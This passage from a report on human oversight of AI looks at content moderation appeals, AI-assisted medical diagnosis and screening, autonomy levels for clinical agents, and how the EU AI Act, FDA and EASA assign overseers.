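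Moderators had therefore judged most of the individual appeals correctly, and the software had detected the pattern, but nobody who understood the policy had reviewed the image and removed it from the bank. Meta later wrote in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it was testing a tool that uses appeals to find the causes of wrongful removals.

### What appeal figures can and can't measure

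The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge moderation decisions, first with the platform and then with an independent dispute body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them.

This does not mean that 30% of all moderation decisions were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 5% of them wrongly. If 10% of users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 1% of the others do, the platform will receive 5,000 justified appeals and 9,500 unjustified ones. About 34% of the appeals should succeed, although only 5% of the removals were wrong. The other 45,000 wrongful removals would go unchallenged.

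Independent bodies see an even smaller and less typical group of cases. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about six platforms between April 2025 and March 2026. These are the results for cases in which its staff could examine the content:

| Type of dispute | Decisions after review | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform removed the content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
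| Platform left the content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended the account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All types | 2,907 | 59% |

Complaints about content left online are especially useful because a platform that studies only its removals will miss these cases. The centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of cases where the platform left up alleged hate speech. But both campaign groups and individuals can submit disputes, so the cases are not a random sample. The centre also judges posts against the platform's own policies, so the figures don't show whether those policies are good.

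Appeals reveal much less about wrongful account bans. People sent the centre more than 14,000 requests to review suspensions, and more than 5,000 fell within its scope. In most cases, the platform did not provide the post that had led to the ban, so the centre found in the user's favour by default, without knowing whether the ban was justified. These rulings show that the appeals process failed, but not how many bans were wrong. Platforms also don't have to follow the centre's decisions. The Oversight Board has agreed, for the first time, to review Meta's approach to disabling accounts, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

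Platforms' own figures can look much better. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram during a quarter. That is a share of everything posted, not of everything removed. At 0.1%, there would be 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts. If Meta had removed 1% of all posts, one removal in ten could have been wrong.

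Meta also reports that wrongful removals more than doubled for a brief period in late 2025 because of a bug. Changes in how reviewers label sampled posts can affect estimates too. The estimated share of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewers' training and procedures.

The European Commission explains that EU platforms must also publish the accuracy and error rates of their automated moderation. A new standard format makes it easier to compare how many decisions each platform makes. To compare error rates fairly, a reader would need to know who rechecked the decisions, in which languages, and whether the sample included posts that the software had left alone.

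Some platforms are employing fewer people who could do this checking. According to its 2023 and 2024 reports to EU regulators, X cut its moderation team by almost 20% and went from covering 11 EU languages to seven. In 2025 TikTok put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk as it moved work elsewhere and relied more on AI. Automation may still reduce mistakes overall, and it spares people from some disturbing images. But when a platform loses its only moderators in a language, it loses both their decisions and its means of checking the classifier in that language. EU law limits this by requiring qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints.

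### Classifiers that follow a written policy

Platforms can now have a language model apply a policy written in ordinary language. A policy expert writes the policy, and the model receives it with each post and returns a verdict, often with a reason. In 2023 OpenAI described a method for developing such policies. Experts label a small set of posts, GPT-4 labels the same posts using only the written policy, and the experts examine the disagreements and clarify the wording. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models designed to apply whatever policy a developer supplies.

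This gives policy experts much more control. With an older classifier, they might have to wait for workers to label thousands of posts under the new rule and for engineers to retrain the model. Now they can change a sentence in the rule and test the result the same day. A surprising verdict may also reveal an ambiguity that has been confusing human moderators.

But the expert who writes the rule can't tell from it how the model will apply it. A Reddit moderator can work out from a word filter which posts it will remove. A language model's verdict also depends on how training has shaped its response to words such as "praise" or "threat", and a new version of the model may respond differently to the same policy. The reason the model gives for a verdict is also generated text and may not explain it accurately.

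A written policy also leaves out much of what the experts know. The Chicago experts could recognise the faces of dead local rappers in a drawing, and one recognised that a handmade card came from a prison. A policy writer could add these examples to the instructions, but only after learning that they mattered, and local gestures and slang would keep changing.

Language remains a difficulty. Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems, including two current multilingual guard models, which are language models built to detect harmful text. Only four of the 55 combinations matched native speakers, so the guard models must have fallen short in at least 18 of their 22. A clearer English policy may not help a model that can't distinguish threats from jokes in Arabic.

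The expert also needs to test the rule on enough posts. If a policy expert checks 100 harmless posts and the model wrongly removes none of them, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. On a platform with ten million harmless posts a day, a 3% error rate would mean 300,000 wrongful removals daily. Testing each language or dialect separately would take many more posts, and someone would have to choose the sample and interpret the results. The design therefore gives domain experts control over the rule, but they still depend on ML specialists to learn what it does at scale.

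### When reviewers disagree about values

Measuring these error rates means assuming that each post has a right answer. Sometimes people disagree because one of them lacks a fact, such as the meaning of a hand gesture, and explaining it may settle the disagreement. But two people can understand a joke about religion equally well and still disagree about whether a platform should allow it. If the platform treats the less common opinion as an error, its classifier will learn the majority's values.

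In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) propose making this choice explicit. Developers train a model on a set of posts, each labeller's judgements of them, and information about the labellers, such as their gender or race. The model learns to predict how each labeller would judge a new post. Someone then decides how many jury seats each group gets. The software repeatedly fills the seats with labellers from those groups, averaging their predicted judgements each time. The final result is the median of these averages.

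For example, suppose a post mocks a minority that makes up 20% of the labellers. Of these minority labellers, 80% consider the post abusive, compared with 20% of the others. Overall, 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32% of labellers consider it abusive, so a majority vote would leave it online. If the minority had eight of the 12 seats on a jury, the expected share of jurors who consider it abusive would be 60%, and the platform would remove it.

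Nobody has made a factual error in this example, and more data would not show which jury is right. The method's advantage is that the people responsible for the policy can see whose opinions determine the result and have to defend their choice of jury. An ML specialist can calculate how a different jury would change the decisions, but has no special authority to choose the jury.

Choosing the jury can be difficult too. Members of a group often disagree, as the two Chicago experts did, and a platform may not know which group a post affects. The jurors' votes are also only predictions based on past labels. If the data include few people from a community, the model may predict their judgements badly, and adding seats for them will repeat those poor predictions. Real members of that community would have to check the predicted verdicts, especially as its language and opinions change.

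## Who should oversee a system that outperforms the experts?

Many medical questions have an answer that experts accept, and in some tests AI systems now find it more often than doctors do. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with only conventional reference sources had a median score of 74%, and those who could also consult GPT-4 scored 76%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

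As a system becomes more accurate, a smaller share of its overseer's overrides will be right, so a doctor who checks a very accurate system could easily make its results worse. But the doctor may also have information that the system lacks, like the nurse who saw a patient's dialysis catheter. An organisation needs a way to use that information without also acting on the doctor's mistaken objections.

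### When do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

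The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One set of experiments shows both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

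By changing the AI's answers, people gained a net 17 correct answers per 100 bird pictures but lost a net four per 100 hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this explanation.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers, and found similar results. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so more than 90% of them can't show whether the person improved or worsened the AI's results. AI agents also chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

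Medical studies show a similar pattern. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 of them and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician working with AI rarely outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones.

The experiments may underestimate people, because few gave participants a chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants were told the right answer after each case in only ten of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. In these studies, people working with AI tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone, while in the others they tended to do slightly worse. Explaining the AI's answers was associated with a clear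 loss when participants had no feedback, but possibly with a gain when they did. None of the studies compared participants with and without feedback, so something else may explain the difference. If feedback does matter, a radiologist who gets biopsy results quickly could become a better overseer than an oncologist who waits six months to learn whether a prediction was right.

### Combining judgements without giving one person the last word

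In more than 95% of the arrangements that Vaccaro and colleagues studied in 2024, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. An organisation could instead collect the person's and the AI's judgements separately and combine them by a fixed rule. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, in the study by Zöller and colleagues, groups of doctors and AI models made more accurate diagnoses than groups of only doctors or only AI models.

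Suppose that an AI system is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, that each of two doctors is right about 80%, and that their errors are independent. If only one doctor is consulted and disagrees with the AI, the AI is right 69% of the time. If both doctors disagree with the AI, the doctors are right 64% of the time. A hospital that overruled the AI only when both doctors disagreed with it would be right in 92.8% of cases, compared with 90% for the AI alone. The doctors would have to answer before seeing the AI's answer or each other's.

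As the AI improves, it takes more doctors to justify overruling it. Once it is right more than about 94% of the time, even two dissenting doctors are probably wrong. This applies when the doctors and the AI judge the same evidence. A single doctor who can point to a fact the AI did not have, such as an allergy missing from the record, may have good reason to overrule it even if it is very accurate.

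### What radiologists did in the Swedish screening trial

In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, AI reduced the radiologists' work without replacing them. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual arrangement, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-supported screening found 80.5% of the cancers, while two radiologists without AI found 73.8%. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer.

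A radiologist still read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score, but looked at the images without the AI's marks first. For scores of 8 to 10, they then looked again with suspicious areas marked.
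4. They decided whether to call the woman back for more tests, and could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. They had instructions to call back the 1% of women at highest risk unless the AI had obviously raised a false alarm.

Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Among the first 80,000 women, the procedure cut readings by 44%, from 83,231 to 46,345. The AI reduced the workload mainly by selecting which images needed a second radiologist.

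The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's own judgement. An earlier Swedish study, led by Karin Dembrower, did test the AI alone. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, it found that the AI was on a par with two radiologists, detecting 246 cancers to their 250. Adding one radiologist raised the AI's total to 261.

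The higher detection rate may also overstate the benefit to patients. Figures in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) show that screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it (338 and 262), but only 11 fewer women were diagnosed with breast cancer before their next screening (82 and 93). This difference could be due to chance. Some of the additional cancers would probably have appeared later, and others might never have caused harm. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses. Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing radiologists with AI.

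### The case for removing clinicians from routine review

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, asking doctors to correct it will probably make care worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of the four authors have financial interests in AI health companies.

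They rely partly on the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. It supports their concern about doctors who have the final say, but it does not show that every way of combining doctors and AI is worse than AI alone. The radiologists in Dembrower's study are a counterexample.

The legal scholar Nicholson Price bases his argument more on the limits of doctors than on the strengths of AI. Price (2025) writes in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that research shows doctors are poorly prepared to take final responsibility for AI's errors. They have little time to check its answers, they tend to defer to it, and many trained before medical schools taught about it. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price added that there is often no suitable doctor available. An AI tool that can do an ophthalmologist's work would be most valuable in a clinic that doesn't have one, but it is useless there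 if an ophthalmologist has to check every answer.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* explains that Price therefore wants regulators and medical organisations to test AI systems with minimal oversight by clinicians. A system that passed could be used where there are few specialists, and experts would audit random samples of its output. Where clinicians remain involved, Price wants hospitals to give them a clear and limited job. Explaining a result kindly to a patient, for example, is a different job from checking whether it is right.

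Something close to this already exists for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which an AI system detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the condition. No specialist checked the images at the time. The task suits this approach because the question is narrow and a false alarm usually leads only to an exam by an eye specialist.

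Suppose that such a system reads 10,000 images a month and is wrong about 1% of them. If experts re-examined a random 500, they should find about five errors. They could investigate whenever they found ten or more, which would happen in about 3% of months even if the error rate hadn't changed. If the error rate rose to 3%, they would have a 93% chance of noticing within a month. But in a normal month the audit would catch only about five of the 100 errors, so it wouldn't help the other 95 patients.

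The audit also assumes that the experts can recognise an error. If the system is better than they are, they may well be wrong when they disagree with it. The auditors would need better evidence than the system had, such as the results of later tests, or at least more time and a second opinion.

### What the doctor may still be needed for

In a commentary described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that medicine involves more than a correct diagnosis. Choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, and patients often differ from the people in clinical trials. For example, an AI system may correctly identify an early prostate cancer and recommend surgery, while the patient prefers regular monitoring to avoid the possible side effects of an operation.

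Parsons and Rodman also argue that somebody must answer for the decision. A doctor who expects to see the patient again and explain any bad result may weigh the options more carefully. They add that this responsibility is real only if the doctor still thinks about the decision. A doctor who signs hundreds of AI outputs without examining them would not meet that condition. Their argument is a good reason for a doctor to choose the treatment with the patient, but it doesn't require a doctor to recheck every scan.

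Another reason for caution is that a system that works well at one hospital can fail at another, as the pneumonia models that recognised the hospital did. But doctors may not help much with this. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, cites an experiment with three difficult tasks in which people working with AI did no better than AI alone on cases unlike its training data. Hospitals need to test the system on their own patients, though Price acknowledges that small hospitals often lack the staff to do so.

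Test results may also fail to predict what happens to patients. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a physician's response to Emanuel and colleagues, cites a randomised trial of an AI system in Kenyan primary care clinics. The system improved the written records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce the number of failed treatments. Before removing doctors, a hospital would need to know that its patients do at least as well without them.

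John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, made a broader objection in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Probably no one would, but that doesn't settle who should read a routine mammogram.

### Can people oversee work they no longer practise?

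If clinicians stop doing a task, they may lose the skill they need to check it. The most direct evidence is still the Polish study of experienced endoscopists. Across 1,443 procedures without AI, the rate at which they found potentially cancerous growths fell by six percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5) after their centres introduced AI. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had measured. Sánchez searched for other direct evidence of lost skill in doctors' diagnoses and found none.

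The study did not compare these centres with others that had no AI, so a seasonal change could also have caused the decline. It also cannot show whether the skill would return with practice.

Losing some skill might be worthwhile if the tool helps doctors find enough additional growths. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found growths in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't. However, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that studies of ordinary practice have cast doubt on these benefits.

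For oversight, the loss of skill matters most when the doctor has to use the same skill as the AI. An endoscopist has to search for growths to catch one that the tool has missed, and will get less practice at searching if the tool usually points them out. The loss matters less when a doctor checks whether a recommended drug suits a patient with kidney disease, because other parts of the job keep that knowledge fresh.

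Hospitals could preserve the skill by scheduling some work without AI and measuring the results. The Swedish trial suggests that this is practical. Its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read mammograms with AI, so they did about half of their sessions without it. For the same reason, the trial doesn't show how well they would perform after years of always using AI. Patients in the sessions without AI might receive worse care, but practising on recorded cases would avoid that.

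### Helping less expert people supervise more capable systems

Even well-practised experts may fall behind if AI keeps improving, so researchers are studying whether AI can help people supervise work they could not do themselves. One model might look for flaws in another's answer, argue against it, or break it into claims small enough to check.

"Sandwiching" tests such help while experts can still mark the results. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts use the model to produce the best answers they can, without help from the experts, who mark the answers at the end.

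For example, suppose junior doctors get 60% of a set of cases right, a model gets 75% and senior specialists get 90%. If the juniors reach 75% with the model's help, they may simply have copied it. If they reach 85%, they must have corrected many of its errors, and the method that helped them may be worth using on harder problems.

In early experiments, people who could question an unreliable chatbot answered more questions correctly than people working alone or the chatbot by itself. In later experiments, two models argued for opposing answers before a less knowledgeable judge. The judges tended to choose the correct answer more often than when a single model argued for one answer. The gains were clearest when the models could quote from a text that the judge had not read, and less consistent on other tasks.

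These experiments mostly used questions with known answers, which are easier to supervise than months of patient care. The AI assistant may also share blind spots with the system it is checking, as Kohli's nine AI judges often did with each other. Once a model is better than every expert, nobody can grade its answers unless later evidence shows whether they were right.

### When does case-by-case review stop being possible?

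A system that reads a scan produces one result to check, but an AI agent might look up a patient's history, order a blood test, interpret it, change a prescription and send the patient a message. If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, only 82% of its runs will be free of errors, assuming the errors are independent.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, divide clinical AI into five levels of autonomy. The examples in this table are illustrations:

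| Level | What the AI does | Example | Does a person approve each action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Provides information | Shows past blood pressure readings | The AI takes no action |
| A1 | Gives advice | Suggests a lower dose | A clinician decides and acts |
| A2 | Prepares an action | Drafts the new prescription | Yes, before it takes effect |
| A3 | Acts within set limits | Changes the dose within an agreed range | No |
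| A4 | Manages care and adapts | Runs the treatment and revises the plan | No |

The same system can be at different levels for different tasks. It might send appointment reminders by itself but need approval to change a prescription.

Case-by-case approval formally ends between A2 and A3, but in practice it can become meaningless at A2. If an agent drafts 300 orders a day, a doctor who spends one minute on each needs five hours to check them. At ten seconds each, checking takes 50 minutes, but the doctor will hardly have time to read the order, let alone the patient's record. Liu and Liu require approval at A2 to be informed and specific to the case, so a doctor who clicks through unread orders has delegated them, whatever the arrangement is called in the hospital's policy.

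One solution is to review fewer actions more carefully. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of medical AI, recommends human oversight before actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences. A doctor might approve every new chemotherapy order but let the agent reschedule blood tests, with a record of each change.

Requiring approval for every action can also remove the benefit of using an agent. In a trial that Medical Economics describes, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose doctors adjusted it. Much of that advantage might disappear if every change had to wait for a doctor.

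At A3, people oversee the agent by setting its limits in advance and checking its results afterwards. Liu and Liu propose that hospitals record what an agent may do, under what conditions, and the evidence that it can do so safely. Hospitals would reduce the agent's authority if those conditions no longer held. Liu and Liu have not tested whether this makes delegated care safe, and they note that a hospital can choose to stay at A1 or A2. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* says existing frameworks do not clearly explain how oversight should change as autonomy increases.

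For an AI agent that adjusts insulin doses, a diabetes specialist could set the largest permitted change in dose, and an ML specialist could monitor how often patients' blood sugar falls too low. Neither would be present when a patient began to feel faint, so the patient or a nurse would still need a way to stop the agent immediately.

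## Whom does the law make the overseer?

The law limits whom organisations can choose to oversee their AI. The EU's AI Act sets conditions for the people who oversee high-risk systems, American law exempts some medical software if a clinician can check its advice, and online platforms and airlines face separate rules. These laws rarely name a profession, and they can leave the work to people who cannot do it. A good test of each rule is whether the person given the duty can detect the failure that lawmakers want to prevent.

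### What the EU's AI Act requires

The Act's high-risk category includes AI for listed uses, such as hiring, and AI in products that need an outside safety assessment, such as most diagnostic software. The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, must choose those people.

The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that a system's design must enable overseers to do. The second column of this table shows who seems best placed to do each, judging by evidence from medicine, aviation and content moderation.

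| What overseers must be able to do | Who is best placed to do it |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | ML specialists for pattern-level failures, operators for case-level errors |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Operators, who receive the recommendations |
| Interpret the output correctly | Operators, with help from domain experts |
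| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Operators |
| Stop the system safely | Operators or their managers |

The Act does not require one person to do all of this. If a hospital gives all these tasks to the treating doctor, monitoring will be the task done least well, because one doctor sees too few cases to notice most declines in the system's performance.

An early draft would have required overseers to "fully understand" the system. The Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021) divided this task into technical, socio-technical and governance layers, and expected engineers to describe accurately what the system could and could not do. The final text requires overseers to "properly understand" its "relevant" capacities and limitations, which is a more realistic standard for a doctor or a recruiter.

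Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. It does not specify whether that competence should be in machine learning or in the subject matter, and paragraph 3 leaves deployers free to organise the work. A hospital could therefore appoint a radiologist, a medical physicist, a data scientist or all three.

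This flexibility is sensible, because a tool that sorts job applications and one that reads scans need different overseers. But a hospital might try to comply by sending its doctors on a short course. In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) argue that clinicians cannot oversee a system without understanding its capabilities, limitations and likely errors. They cite a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

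The requirement for authority could have more effect. The Californian nurse who doubted a sepsis alert had to follow the protocol unless a physician approved an override. An EU hospital that assigned a nurse in that position to oversee the system would struggle to show that the nurse had the necessary authority.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system, and to suspend it and report the problem if they have reason to think it presents a risk. This duty falls on the organisation, which can examine its cases together. However, deployers must monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use", so a hospital might not check whether the system is equally accurate for different groups of patients if the provider's instructions don't mention it.

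*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) compares the Act with the EU's medical device law, using the example of a system that reads prostate scans. If the system is highly confident that a patient has no significant cancer, its answer becomes the final diagnosis without a radiologist checking it. Radiologists see only the remaining scans, so they cannot catch a cancer that the system has wrongly ruled out.

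The AI Act has much more detailed rules on human oversight than the device law, but the device law has a useful requirement that the Act lacks: manufacturers must report statistically significant increases in non-serious incidents. This makes the company that can compare the most hospitals responsible for finding patterns, though it will learn of missed cancers only if hospitals discover and report them. Shojaei and colleagues found that official guidance on human oversight remains limited.

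The Act requires more than one overseer for one use, identifying people remotely, such as by matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks prevent one person from copying the other, but both may still make the same mistake if the photograph is blurred. The requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if two checks are disproportionate under EU or national law.

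### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems without changing the wording of either article. The rules for listed uses such as hiring will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

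Systems already in use before these dates will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption suits clinical AI poorly, because a model can fail after a change in patients or scanners even if its design stays the same. Under the Act, a private hospital would then have no duty to monitor an older model for dataset shift, although medical device law would still apply to the manufacturer.

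The omnibus also weakened a duty that already applies to all AI systems. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support it, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need the "necessary competence" once Article 26 applies.

### The American test for medical software

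The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under a law that Congress passed in 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
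3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, instead of relying primarily on them.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the agency revised twice in January, explains how it interprets these conditions. The revised guidance allows more products to reach the market without prior FDA review, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026). For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

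The FDA recommends that developers satisfy the fourth condition by describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. Clinicians should be able to judge whether the data represent their patients and whether the developers used separate data for development and validation. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data for the current patient.

The test therefore assumes that clinicians have the knowledge and time to assess this information, and that they will use it. They are well suited to assessing some of it. In the radiotherapy survey, oncologists did relatively well on questions about biased or outdated clinical data, but medical physicists were stronger on model validation. The law also depends on what the software is intended to let clinicians do, so a developer does not have to show that clinicians catch the software's errors. The FDA says only that some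 developers may need to test whether clinicians can use the information.

The FDA excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption, partly because automation bias increases when there is little time to consider other information. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease might therefore be exempt, while one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours would not be. The exemption also excludes tools that analyse X-rays or mammograms, the kinds of images on which clinicians in experiments accepted many wrong suggestions.

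A clinician using exempt software has a reasonable chance of catching an error such as a recommended drug that conflicts with a known allergy. Detecting a pattern of errors across patients is much harder. Penn's mortality score, for example, might qualify for the exemption. An oncologist who looked at a low score could spot the problem from a note about missing blood tests. But a wrongly low score produced no prompt, so Penn's oncologists had no recommendation to review.

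Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement "has no effect" on whether an AI system is high-risk (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026). Developers must provide for human oversight to comply with the EU's high-risk rules, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. In the US, by contrast, a clinician's ability to check the software can exempt its developer from device regulation.

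### Complaints to online platforms

The main rule on human oversight of content moderation, which is not one of the AI Act's high-risk uses, is Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act. It requires platforms to decide users' complaints about moderation decisions under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means. The original decision can still be fully automatic, so nobody has to look at a removed post unless the user complains.

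The Act does not define "appropriately qualified", so someone who knows the platform's rules but not Palestinian Arabic could probably supervise a complaint about a post in that dialect, despite being unable to judge the post. Very large platforms must publish figures on their moderators for each official EU language, but Arabic is not one of them.

If the user complains, a qualified reviewer who understands the post can correct a mistaken decision about it. The reviewer may not be able to correct the cause of the mistake, as happened with the Colombian police cartoon. Other articles of the same law require the companies that run very large platforms to assess the risks of their moderation systems every year. These companies have the data to find repeated mistakes and the power to change the software.

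### Europe's proposals for aviation

The AI Act affects aviation only indirectly. When EU authorities write detailed aviation rules for AI safety components, they must take the Act's design requirements into account, including Article 14. This obligation does not cover Article 26, so any duty on airlines to appoint competent overseers must come from aviation law.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal for such rules in November 2025. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, reports that a second proposal will connect them to existing regulations. Under the first proposal, organisations would have to define performance indicators for an AI system and detect deviations from them, while its users would have to understand its limits and be able to intervene safely. This division of duties largely passes the test,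 because the organisation can compare many flights and the crew can respond to events during a flight.

In a paper for other aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. Simulating the MCAS failure with all its alerts would have shown that Boeing's assumption about how 737 MAX pilots would respond was unrealistic.

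EASA also takes a stricter view than the FDA of when a human check can replace regulation. An AI tool that an aviation organisation uses may not need formal qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". For example, software that looks for cracks in photographs of engine parts might not need qualification if an inspector examines every photograph without relying on the software. It would need qualification if the inspector looked only at the photographs it flagged, because nobody would catch the cracks it missed. Under the American test for medical software, it is enough that a clinician can review the advice.

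The proposals become harder to apply when no operator is present. In June, EASA (2026) released a concept paper for comment that covers advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA's questions for regulators include who remains responsible for a decision in such cases.

### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how, after an accident, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots had stalled the aircraft. Many public accounts concentrated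 on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish also points to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in a confusing emergency.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argue that doctors now face a similar problem, because regulators' reliance on them shifts responsibility for AI safety away from developers. They describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the AI's answer could lead to unnecessary treatment, but a doctor who rejects it has the extra work of justifying and documenting the decision, and may be liable if the AI was right.

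The power to override a tool is less useful when overriding is much riskier for the doctor than agreeing. Suppose the tool flags 100 lumps that the doctor considers harmless, and three of them are cancer. If the doctor overrides every flag, 97 patients avoid an unnecessary biopsy and three are diagnosed late. The 97 have little reason to thank the doctor, but each of the three has a record showing that the doctor rejected a correct warning. A doctor who worries about being sued might therefore order all 100 biopsies, even if most of the patients would have preferred to wait.

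The AI Act itself does not put this risk on the doctor. Its fines, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk rules, fall on the provider, deployer or other responsible party, according to Dennstädt and colleagues. But patients can sue under national negligence law, and employers and professional bodies can discipline staff. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions. A hospital could therefore use its training records to blame the doctor, even if the doctor had no realistic chance of detecting the fault.

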